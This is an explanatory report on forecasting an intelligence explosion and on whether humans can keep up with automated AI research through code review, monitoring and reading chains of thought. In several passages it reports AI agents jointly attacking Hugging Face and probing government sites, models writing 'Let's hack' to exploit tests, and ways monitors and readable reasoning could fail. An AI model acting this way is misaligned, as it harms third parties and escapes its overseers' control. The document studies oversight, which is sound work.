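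Suppose also that AI systems do all the research and that the stock of computing hardware stays fixed. Software that is twice as good then does research twice as fast, perhaps because the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. In suitable units,

dR/dt = S.

To double S, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling multiplies R by the same factor from a larger starting point, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research. But the software is now twice as good, so the work goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

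2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter, and if r is below 1, they get longer. Here is what happens when the first doubling takes four months:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 13 months | 13 days |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 25 months | 8 months |
| 1 | 1 | 40 months | 40 months |
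| 0.8 | 1.19 | 98 months | 46 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as capable. At r = 2, the model predicts infinitely many doublings in less than 14 months, which is impossible, so it must stop being accurate before then.

An error in r matters much more when r is near 1, because it can change whether growth speeds up or slows down. If r is 2.1 rather than 2, the first ten doublings finish about two weeks sooner. But suppose one forecaster thinks r is 1.05 and another thinks it is 0.95. They expect the second doubling to take 3.87 and 4.15 months respectively, a difference of about eight days, and even after ten doublings their forecasts differ by only about a year. Yet the first forecaster's curve reaches infinity after about ten years, while the second's keeps slowing forever.

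### What the past record says about r

The best-known estimates come from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on AI progress. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9, all above 1, the threshold for explosive growth. But the 90 per cent intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last excludes a slowdown. If the first doubling takes four months, the first ten could take anywhere from 11 months to about 13,000 years under the second interval.

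Chan and colleagues also calculate how quickly progress would accelerate at the central values. Where the simple model has only r, theirs has two parameters, λ and β. λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at once, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The returns to research are λ divided by β. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months. AI would then advance as far in five weeks or so as it now does in a year.

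A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which would imply that each researcher gets more done when there are more of them. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes λ to be at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate. If we set λ to 1 and keep the same r, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months. This is still very fast, so the high λ changes the predicted date but not the conclusion.

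A more serious problem is what to measure. In the simple model, S has to be measured so that doubling it doubles the rate of research. Efficiency in running AI systems fits, since a company that needs half as much computing per automated researcher can run twice as many. But the existing estimates use training efficiency, and nobody knows how a gain there translates into a larger or better workforce. Suppose that doubling training efficiency raises the effective workforce by only 41 per cent, a factor of the square root of 2. An estimated r of 1.4 then becomes 0.7, which implies a slowdown instead of an explosion. The estimates could also be too low, because many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one brilliant one, in which case an improvement in ability speeds up research more than the same improvement in numbers.

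Chan and colleagues point out several other possible biases. The historical estimates come from years in which computing power was also growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware, which would make r too high. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make r too low. Ho and Whitfill measured the number of researchers by counting paper authors, and the result depends on which neighbouring fields are included. Economists have mostly tested models like these on growth of a few per cent a year, and never on anything that grows as fast as an intelligence explosion would.

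### Whether the easy gains run out

The dispute about r predates the symbol. In the 1998 debate that Finney and colleagues record, Hanson quoted a simple picture of runaway growth from Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Staring into the Singularity*. In this picture, human engineers double computer speeds every two years. Once computers do the engineering, the next doubling still takes two years of their own time, but they now run twice as fast, so only one year passes for everyone else. The doubling after that takes six months, and computer speeds soon reach infinity.

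Hanson objected that nothing in the history of computing looked like Yudkowsky's picture, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last. The human population had tripled since 1930, but the doubling time of computer hardware had not shrunk to match. He also doubted that hiring twice as many computer engineers next year would halve it. Yudkowsky's picture assumes that the hundredth doubling takes no more work than the first, which in the simple model requires r to be infinite. Hanson was therefore right to object, but his objection shows only that r is finite. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the picture as an illustration of feedback, not a technical argument.

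Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, considered the whole economy. He expected that "the best projects will be done first", so the return on new investment may fall over time, even as technology makes each remaining project more attractive. He also thought a single new technology was unlikely to produce explosive growth, because it would have to improve almost every kind of investment, including the worst that anyone still makes. If electricity became almost free to generate, for example, the economy would gain little at first, because most of what consumers pay for electricity covers its delivery.

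The simple model already includes the loss of easy gains, so that loss alone doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. At r = 1.2, each doubling of software takes 78 per cent more research than the last, but progress still accelerates because research speeds up by 100 per cent. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 138 per cent more research, and the same speedup isn't enough to make progress accelerate. Hanson's objection therefore succeeds only if the gains get harder faster than the researchers get better.

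The objection is stronger as a warning that r won't stay constant. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits, but they don't know how much progress would come before then. A forecaster could estimate r correctly from past data and still be badly wrong about the future if the remaining improvements differ in kind from the earlier ones.

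Hanson was writing about the growth of the world economy, which can be slow while AI software improves quickly. A software explosion could start and finish in a few data centres before it affected consumer prices.

### Hardware and experiments

So far, the model assumes that research speeds up in step with software, which is true only if the researchers have everything else they need. The most disputed potential shortage is computing power, or compute. AI researchers test ideas by training models on chips, and if the number of researchers grows a thousandfold while the number of chips doesn't, most of them may spend their time waiting for chips.

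Better software reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, but it doesn't let a company run more useful experiments if these must grow in proportion to its largest training run. Suppose a company can run 1,000 experiments a month, and each must be a thousandth of the size of its largest training run to be informative. When its software becomes twice as efficient, it could run 2,000 experiments of the old size. But the effective size of its largest training run has also doubled, so each experiment must be twice as large to be informative, and the company can still run only 1,000 a month.

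Chan and colleagues report that Whitfill and Wu analysed the limited data available in 2025 and found that a software-driven explosion is not possible if experiments have to grow like this. It is unclear whether they do. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when trained with a lot of compute but rather small ones when trained with little, so small experiments would have understated its benefits. But researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small training runs to much larger ones, and automated researchers might get better at this. AI companies could help answer the question by recording how often small experiments correctly predict the results of large ones.

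Tasks that AI systems can't do may also slow self-improvement. If the systems finish 95 per cent of a project instantly and humans do the remaining 5 per cent at the old speed, the project goes only 20 times as fast, however good the systems become at their share. A forecaster who expects an explosion must therefore expect the human share to keep shrinking. Davidson and colleagues found in a 2026 paper, cited by Chan and colleagues, that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion despite such tasks. Nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

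Data is another possible limit. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress past 2028, and people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems that are better than they are. In mathematics and coding, models can learn from their own attempts because a computer can quickly check whether they worked. AI research shares some of this advantage, since an automated researcher can change a training program and measure the result. Biology mostly lacks it, so an explosion might produce superb programmers long before equally good biologists.

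### The time it takes to go round

A large training run can last three months or more, and a new system can't help build its successor until it exists. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and he thinks other modellers have neglected it. In the simple model, each tiny improvement speeds up research immediately, as if a company replaced its AI systems every second.

If r is again 2 but the company replaces its systems only every three months, and the systems do research at a constant rate in between, the software takes about 21 months to become a thousand times as capable, compared with 13 in the smooth model. Its capability also never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of generations fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. Ord proves that this holds for any fixed generation time, no matter how much each generation improves on the last.

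Longer generations delay the growth, but this is only partly reassuring because they also give people fewer intermediate systems to learn from. In the same example, the sixth replacement leaves the software about 110 times as capable as at the start, and the seventh about 1,200 times. Outsiders would see three months without a replacement and then an elevenfold jump in capability.

Growth can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If successive generations take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, infinitely many fit into 4 years. If they take 1 year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, they also become arbitrarily short, but their total length has no limit, so growth never reaches infinity. Ord considers it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Changing the software around a model may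 take seconds, but designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and the quick improvements would soon run out if the slow ones stalled.

Ord finds another course more plausible. Progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI systems take over the work, generation times fall and growth speeds up until generation times reach a minimum. Growth then continues at a steady but much higher exponential rate, and finally levels off as the possible improvements run out. To someone who saw only the middle of this process, growth would look like a runaway. They would still have reason to worry, since Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

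### Extending the curve or knowing the mechanism

Ord argues that outsiders can't tell by measurement alone whether capability will reach infinity in a finite time. Suppose it grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after. In many economic models, this would be the start of a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. But if the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, no such date exists. Any finite stretch of growth is consistent with both outcomes, because the difference depends on the whole future course of the process. A measured r above 1 is still evidence for an explosion, but weaker evidence than the simple model implies.

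Even the claim that growth is accelerating may depend on the scale used to measure it. A chess program that gains 100 Elo points every year improves at a constant rate in Elo, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow by 78 per cent a year, so the odds rise by a larger amount each year.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a forecaster who did know where the threshold was. Enrico Fermi started the first human-made nuclear chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron in the uranium pile led to one step later. When k is below 1 the reaction levels off, and when k is above 1 it grows. Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium, so he had neutron-absorbing rods in place. As his team drew the last rod out in stages, the neutron count rose and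 levelled off each time. Before the final pull he announced that this time it would keep climbing, and it did, doubling every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

In that pile k was 1.0006. The neutron count grew slowly because a small fraction of the neutrons arrive late. Without them, it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. Fermi's understanding of uranium let him predict that the count would keep rising. A technician who only extended the curve on the chart would have predicted that it would level off again, as it had after every earlier pull of the control rod.

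Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands intelligence very well, and he doesn't claim that an intelligence explosion would resemble a nuclear chain reaction. Forecasting an intelligence explosion is harder because a capable AI system that meets a shortage of chips will look for a way around it, whereas uranium doesn't push the control rods back out. A forecast that relies on a bottleneck therefore depends partly on no human or machine finding a way around it.

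He proposed that both sides replace their rival analogies with return-on-investment curves, which show how much improvement each side expects from a given amount of thought, computing power or research. Someone who expects self-improvement to fizzle out might hold that exponentially more effort produces only a constant gain. Someone who expects an explosion might point out that human ancestors didn't need ten times as long for each gain in intelligence as for the one before. Each side would have to say which historical facts its curves explain and which would count against them. Researchers could then put all the curves into a common model, discard the combinations that don't fit the historical record, and see what range of futures remained.

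Ho and Whitfill's work on r carries out part of this programme by turning a vague disagreement about diminishing returns into a numerical estimate with an error bar. But it covers only one family of curves, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a set broad enough to contain something like the truth. Ord shows that some faster-than-exponential growth patterns, which the usual formula can't represent, never approach a point where they become infinite. Yudkowsky didn't expect the programme to yield a date for an intelligence explosion, which he gave as an example of something people would like to know but probably can't.

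A more modest question is whether the process has started to sustain itself. As Chan and colleagues report, Cunningham and others (2026) define "self-sustaining acceleration" as the point at which AI systems can keep speeding up AI progress even if the number of human researchers and the amount of hardware stop growing. An explosion driven by software can't happen without it. Chan and colleagues rely on this work when they judge that newer systems are probably close to the threshold. Estimating the returns to research well requires knowing how AI companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and running automated researchers, and most of those figures exist only inside the companies. A reporting law could remove much of this obstacle to forecasting, which comes from missing data rather than the limits of human understanding. Ord suggests that such a law might also cover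 generation times.

### What AI researchers expect

People who build AI systems have seen some of this evidence, and they disagree as well. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited. Seven interviewees worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

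Seventeen of the 25 researchers interviewed described much the same path, in which AI systems first help with programming, then take over parts of a research project, and eventually run whole projects. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only one or two rejected the idea of recursive self-improvement. They disagreed about what would follow. Sixteen raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned compute as a limit, and 5 mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected good ideas to be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that even experts can't tell beforehand which ideas will transform a field.

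Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers said they had seen earlier predictions of failure proved wrong. Sceptics replied that the companies depend on investors and have a reason to exaggerate. Both explanations could be true, and we can't determine r from either.

Field and colleagues did not choose their sample at random, and people who find the subject absurd may have been less willing to spend an hour on it. The counts are therefore weak evidence about AI researchers in general, but better evidence that experts disagree about pace. One company researcher compared the singularity to an event horizon, the boundary that hides the inside of a black hole, because they couldn't picture what lay beyond such fast self-improvement. Yet the same researcher thought one could "put it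 on a calendar" when AI systems would manage 40-hour tasks, perhaps after five more doublings.

### Forecasts and their record

That calendar relies on a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a system can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. Chan and colleagues report that the horizon doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the recent trend continues, AI systems should be able to complete research projects of several months by the middle of 2028. The forecast depends heavily on which trend is used, because over two years the slower one multiplies the horizon by 11 and the faster one by 256.

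The measure also has limits as a guide to an explosion. METR's tasks go up to only 16 hours of human work, so its present tests couldn't confirm a 40-hour horizon. Ord adds that a time horizon resembles the average time between failures. A machine that fails on one task in a hundred completes about a hundred between failures, and a machine that never fails completes infinitely many. The horizon could therefore become infinite if a system merely became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test.

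Published views in 2026 still vary widely. Chan and colleagues want governments to take seriously the possibility that AI systems will do all AI research within a few years, and they think acceleration could follow. The academics Field and colleagues interviewed expected more obstacles, and some thought full automation would first require conceptual breakthroughs. Ord's view is somewhere in between. He expects limits on the most extreme growth but not necessarily a manageable pace. The interviews took place about a year before the other two papers appeared, and AI systems took over much more of the companies' research in that time, so some of the sceptics may have changed their minds.

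Older forecasts give little reason to trust precise dates. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. According to the record that Finney and colleagues keep, Yudkowsky claimed in 1998 that he could build a superhuman system within five years, given a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project and computing power equal to a human brain. He expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. He never got such a project, so the forecast is untested, but decades of work by much larger teams make five years look very optimistic.

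Hanson fitted his economic model to growth since 1750 and found that the world might enter a period of very fast growth around 2150. Another of his curve fits, to the shrinking doubling times of the world economy, suggested a singularity in the twenty-first century, so his dates differed by decades depending on the curve he chose. In *Singularity*, he said that he had never ruled a singularity out and objected only that its supporters had no coherent argument.

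In 1998, Vinge rated a very sudden takeoff as the most likely outcome. He ranked no Singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage complex software, and ranked gentler versions lower. This ranking is consistent with the table for r, since a forecaster who doesn't know whether r is above or below 1 should expect something very fast or very slow, and has less reason to bet on the middle.

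He was more definite about when it would begin. In his 1993 essay he wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and the window has a little over four years left. Even if his date is right, it is not evidence of how fast events will move afterwards.

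## Keeping up with the speed and volume of automated research

Someone who predicted the exact day an intelligence explosion would start could still lose track of it within a week, because following events as they happen depends on how fast people can take in work compared with how fast it arrives. If a clerk can sort 500 letters an hour and 600 arrive, she falls another 100 behind each hour, even if she reads every address perfectly.

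### Watching in slow motion

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagined how a society of software minds running on ever-faster computers might look to outsiders. Events soon move too fast for the outsiders to follow, so they record them and study the recordings in slow motion, falling further behind as they do. Later the society does more than their equipment can record, and they can monitor only coarse statistics, much as a physicist can measure the temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules. Hutter doubted that outsiders would still connect these statistics with intelligence, and thought they might believe they were watching an interesting physical process.

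This is an "inward" explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter is turned into ever more efficient computers. In an outward explosion, the computers spread through more and more matter, and outsiders face more serious problems than a backlog of recordings. Hutter expected them to lose the competition for resources and eventually have nowhere to flee.

In the inward case, the observers' lag grows quickly even if the society's speed stays constant. If the society runs 100 times as fast as they do and they replay everything at a speed they can follow, then after a year of watching they will have reached only the fourth day of that year.

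The insiders could slow down when talking to outsiders, giving them information at what Hutter calls the "maximal digestible rate". The outsiders could then follow what they heard, but the insiders would choose what to tell them. Connecting outsiders' brains to computers would help only for a while, because a brain has a limited capacity. Someone who kept adding artificial parts would eventually be mostly artificial, and so an insider.

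Replaying recordings in slow motion also solves only the problem of speed. Hutter pointed out that outsiders could understand the recordings if intelligence has an upper limit and humans are not far below it. He thought humans were unlikely to be that close to the limit, though he couldn't rule it out.

He supported his pessimism with an argument from information theory. Minds that want to save memory will compress their data, and perfectly compressed data look exactly like random noise. But outsiders with the right program could decompress the data, so the argument shows only that they might need help from insiders.

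AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) still write code in programming languages that people know. Their written reasoning may not show how they reached a decision, but people can read the code if they have time. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI can produce work that experts couldn't understand.

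### What the companies count

The most detailed public figures on the volume of automated research come from the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) covers the code that its AI system Claude writes. On 17 September, Anthropic published a broader index of automation, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* OpenAI published *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026.

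| Company and period | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Share of lines merged into its production code that it can trace to Claude | More than 80% |
| Anthropic, April to June 2026 | Lines merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times as many |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% |
| OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | Agents' running time in its research organisation, compared with human working time | 3.1 times as much |

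The companies produced all these figures themselves. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access to its internal systems and data as its own employees have, which could eventually allow an independent check.

The share was in the low single digits before February 2025. The 80 per cent figure is probably a slight underestimate, because Anthropic can't trace every line and other software generated some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, but they also counted scripts and experimental code.

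Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because more code isn't necessarily better code. In a March 2026 poll of 130 members of its research teams, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output from AI, and the company suspects even this was too high. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output, if the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones. He notes that some colleagues disagree, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

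Whether reviewers can keep up, though, depends more on the number of lines of code than on their value. Reviewers have to read a program even if it is long-winded, and it will probably take them longer than a concise one.

The 26 per cent figure measures delegation on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. Claude "leads" at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. At AL3, it does large parts of the task under close direction. Mint reports that more than 90 per cent of the work had reached AL3 or higher by August, and none had reached AL5. The share at AL4 had been below 1 per cent in February. Anthropic drew on internal records such as staff messages, and its models made the ratings, according to its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. As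 Bodkin and colleagues point out, a person can supervise and approve an AL4 task without understanding the result.

OpenAI's ratio compares working hours and doesn't measure output. An agent that runs for eight hours may produce far more text than a person does in a working day, or may spend most of the time waiting for an experiment. Still, the trend is clear, since agents' total running time was below total human working time until June. OpenAI also announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours, so they were evidently still following much of that work.

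### Reading half a million lines

A single project can show how much there is to read. A port rewrites a program for a different language or system. The July 2026 port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, came to 535,496 lines in 11 days, or about 48,700 a day.

If a reviewer reads 400 lines an hour for eight hours a day, or 3,200 lines a day, a complete reading would take about 167 person-days. This rate is an assumption, and few people could keep it up with full attention. A lone reviewer who started when the project did would have read 35,200 lines by the end of the eleventh day. She would still be working through the first day's code, a small-scale example of the growing lag Hutter describes.

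Sixteen reviewers could keep pace if they worked every day. If they reviewed at half the assumed rate, the project would need 31. A large company can find that many people for one important project, but it would struggle if it started a project of this size every week.

A port is also easier to check than most research, because people can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. They can learn a lot about the new code this way without reading it. A new method for training AI systems, for example, has no old version to compare it with.

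### When changes outnumber reviewers

The experience of one software company shows what people do when they can't read everything. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the code. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each completed within a year. After ten months, the company had nearly reached the target.

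By then the total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical pull request had also grown from 35 to 61 lines.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Given the growth in volume, this implies about nine times as many changes that no human reviewed. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap, and their coverage rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent.

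The share of pull requests that drew a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39 to about 21 per cent. People commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, which is close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. One would expect this if people can read only a limited amount carefully and approve the rest.

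Code quality didn't visibly decline. Developers were no more likely to undo a change after merging it, and those who had merged AI-written code didn't fix bugs in it unusually often afterwards. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that their measures miss many defects and provide little evidence about how easy the code will be to maintain. The company makes customer-support software, so its experience is only indirect evidence about AI research, where an error in a training method could be much harder to spot.

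Other evidence suggests that AI-written code doesn't take less effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds when reviewing AI-written code than human-written code. Bodkin and colleagues found that output had grown in leading open-source AI projects while human review comments per line had fallen. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

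People may also become less able to review work. In randomised experiments that Bodkin and colleagues cite, developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at understanding its concepts, reading its code and finding errors. If that effect persists at work, the people who delegate most will gradually become slower reviewers.

Anthropic describes human review as a new bottleneck in its own work. Claude now reads proposed changes before they enter the company's code. When Anthropic tested Claude on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website claude.ai. Engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the automated review is useful, but it would still have let about two-thirds of them through.

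### Noticing late

People can also fall behind because they don't know that anything needs their attention. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

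Working out what had happened took longer. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI's discovery. It reported that about 700 of about 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At one item a minute, a person would need about 146 working days to read 70,000.

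The nine-day delay may have come from gaps in OpenAI's monitoring rather than from people reading too slowly. OpenAI later expanded the monitoring to cover more, which suggests that it had been missing some of what its agents did. The 37 days are better evidence about volume, though some of the time in any investigation goes into checking and writing up the findings.

The public can learn about incidents later than the company does. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, linked the pause to incidents during the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed United States government sites. OpenAI disclosed these incidents in late September. It may have known about them for some time by then, so the delay between the incidents and their disclosure is an upper limit on how long the company took to notice.

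### Doing without a full reading

Large organisations work even though nobody reads everything they produce. At the company that He and colleagues studied, no one understood the whole program, even before AI arrived. The code had grown to about 6.5 million lines. Reading 3,200 lines a day, one person would need eight years of working days to finish it, and most of it would have changed by then.

But a person had written nearly every part of the program, and usually a second person had looked at it, so if something broke, the company could find someone who knew that part. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90 per cent of new pull requests, and nearly a third of all pull requests had no human reviewer. Some of the developers who requested those changes will have read them carefully, but others may not have, so there may now be parts of the program that nobody has ever understood.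 The comparison with ordinary firms is reassuring only if somebody understands each part that matters.

Random checks are cheaper than a full reading. Bodkin and colleagues, who want auditors to question staff about samples of their work, show how many checks are needed. If a fraction f of the items is faulty, the chance of finding at least one faulty item in n random checks is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

Sampling can find faults even in a very large volume of research. If a quarter of the items are faulty, 17 random checks give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one faulty item, and if one in twenty is faulty, 90 checks give the same chance. These numbers are almost the same for ten thousand items as for ten billion.

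Rare decisions are hard to find through random checks. Mint reports that Anthropic's automated monitor analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A person checking decisions at random would have to review about 108,000 to have a 90 per cent chance of finding one that the monitor blocked.

Sampling catches misconduct that spreads through a large group of agents more easily than misconduct by a single agent. The attack on Hugging Face was a rare event, but about 700 of the 1,200 agents took part, so anyone who examined three of them at random after the attack would have had a 93 per cent chance of picking at least one participant. The checker would still have had to look at the right group of agents in the right week and recognise the evidence of the attack.

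Automated monitors can look for rare events by examining everything. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor checked all their actions first, usually within seconds, and a second system examined their activity afterwards. The second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most urgent cases reached a person. Spending ten minutes on each flagged transcript would have taken more than 400 people working full time. People can manage 50 cases, but they see the most urgent ones only if the software ranks them correctly. They could test the ranking by also reading some transcripts ranked near the bottom.

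A manager who can't read 48,700 lines a day can read a two-page summary of them, but she then relies on whoever wrote it. She can check some summaries against the original work. If one summary in ten leaves out something important, checking 22 at random gives her a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. If only one in a thousand does, she has to check about 2,300 for the same chance.

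Coarse statistics are enough for some purposes. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a human four years. People could see the reduction from the error count without reading the fixes, but they would need a different measurement to find out whether the fixes had created a security hole. Hutter's outsiders, left with only coarse statistics, might still be able to tell that something was overheating.

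Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders trying to judge whether an intelligence explosion has begun could track the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and the pace of efficiency improvements. Both measures are coarse, but a regulator could follow them without reading any of the research if the companies reported them honestly and soon enough.

People could also make the research wait for them and still finish sooner than before. Suppose a project used to take 100 days, of which people spent 10 reading the results. If agents did everything else instantly, people could still read every line and finish in 10 days. For this to work, the agents' output would have to be concise and well organised. If they wrote eight times as much code for the same project, the reading would take 80 days and nearly all of the speedup would be gone.

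OpenAI's response to the events of July shows that a company can slow its research, but that the slowdown may be narrower than it appears. For two weeks, OpenAI paused the reward-based part of training for its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its controls. On 7 August it placed further restrictions on Astra, its most capable model. Over the following week, the computing power it used for this kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, but its researchers shifted computing power to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the reduction.

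## Reading the reasoning and inner workings of AI systems

If every AI system stopped for ten years, people would have time to go through everything the systems had written and every number stored inside them, but that would help only if they could understand what they found.

Outsiders could read a system's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many current systems write out before they answer or act. Researchers can also examine activations, the numbers a network computes to produce each word. Engineers can copy every activation exactly, but copying them doesn't reveal what any of the numbers mean.

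### Why hard problems leave a written trace

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it sends lists of numbers up through a fixed stack of layers in one pass, and each layer does arithmetic on what it receives from below. A higher layer's results can reach a lower layer only through the token the model writes, which enters at the bottom of the stack on the next pass.

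*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues for reading models' chains of thought because a model can do only a limited number of consecutive steps before it has to write something down. The paper, by about 40 researchers from AI companies, universities and other institutes, draws on existing work and reports no new experiments. Suppose a network has 100 layers, each able to do one step, and a problem takes 1,000 steps that each depend on the one before. The model can do at most 100 steps in a single pass, so it has to write something down at least nine times before it can answer.

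This guarantees that the text contains something the model needs, but not that people can understand it. A model could in principle use English words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think today's models mostly don't, because they first learn from enormous amounts of human writing and keep using words much as people do.

Models also tend to write out reasoning when they don't have to, which often reveals misbehavior. But on an easy task, an innocent-looking chain of thought is weak evidence of good behavior, because the model could have done the incriminating reasoning without writing it down. Reasoning that is too long for the model to do without writing does leave a record.

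Reading models' written reasoning has already caught a good deal of harmful behavior. Models that exploited flaws in their tests have written "Let's hack", and one that fell for a malicious web page wrote that it was transferring money because the website had told it to. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, says that chains of thought were one of the only ways investigators could piece together the attack on Hugging Face. But nobody knows in how many of these cases the model needed to write its reasoning down. Some harmful actions need hardly any reasoning, and there will be more of them as people trust AI systems with more important tasks.

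### How the text could stop being readable

Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct answers, without grading the reasoning that leads to them. This gives a model no direct incentive to make its reasoning look innocent, but it doesn't reward clear English either. With enough of this training, the written reasoning may drift into language that people can't follow.

Developers could counter the drift by grading the reasoning too, but the model would then learn to write reasoning that scores well, which may no longer reflect how it reaches its decisions. Grading only the final answers can also have some of this effect, because the same parts of the network usually produce the answers and the reasoning.

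In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explains that the company hid the chain of thought of an early reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to shield it from pressure to supervise it, and secondarily to stop others from training their own models on it. When this text is hidden, even a regulator with unlimited time may have nothing to read unless the company gives her access. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether to show the text to users, since complaints about its contents could push developers to tidy it up.

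A different architecture could remove the need for text altogether. In a looped transformer, the output of a group of layers goes back into the same group several times before the model writes anything. If the 100-layer network ran half of its layers ten times, a single pass would cover 550 steps, and the 1,000-step problem would need one written note instead of nine. The intermediate results would still exist as activations, but people couldn't simply read them as they read text.

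Kahn reports that OpenAI used this technique in part of Astra. Pachocki replied that the company had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible. Several of the safety experts who objected worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might loop far more of the network.

### A less readable model

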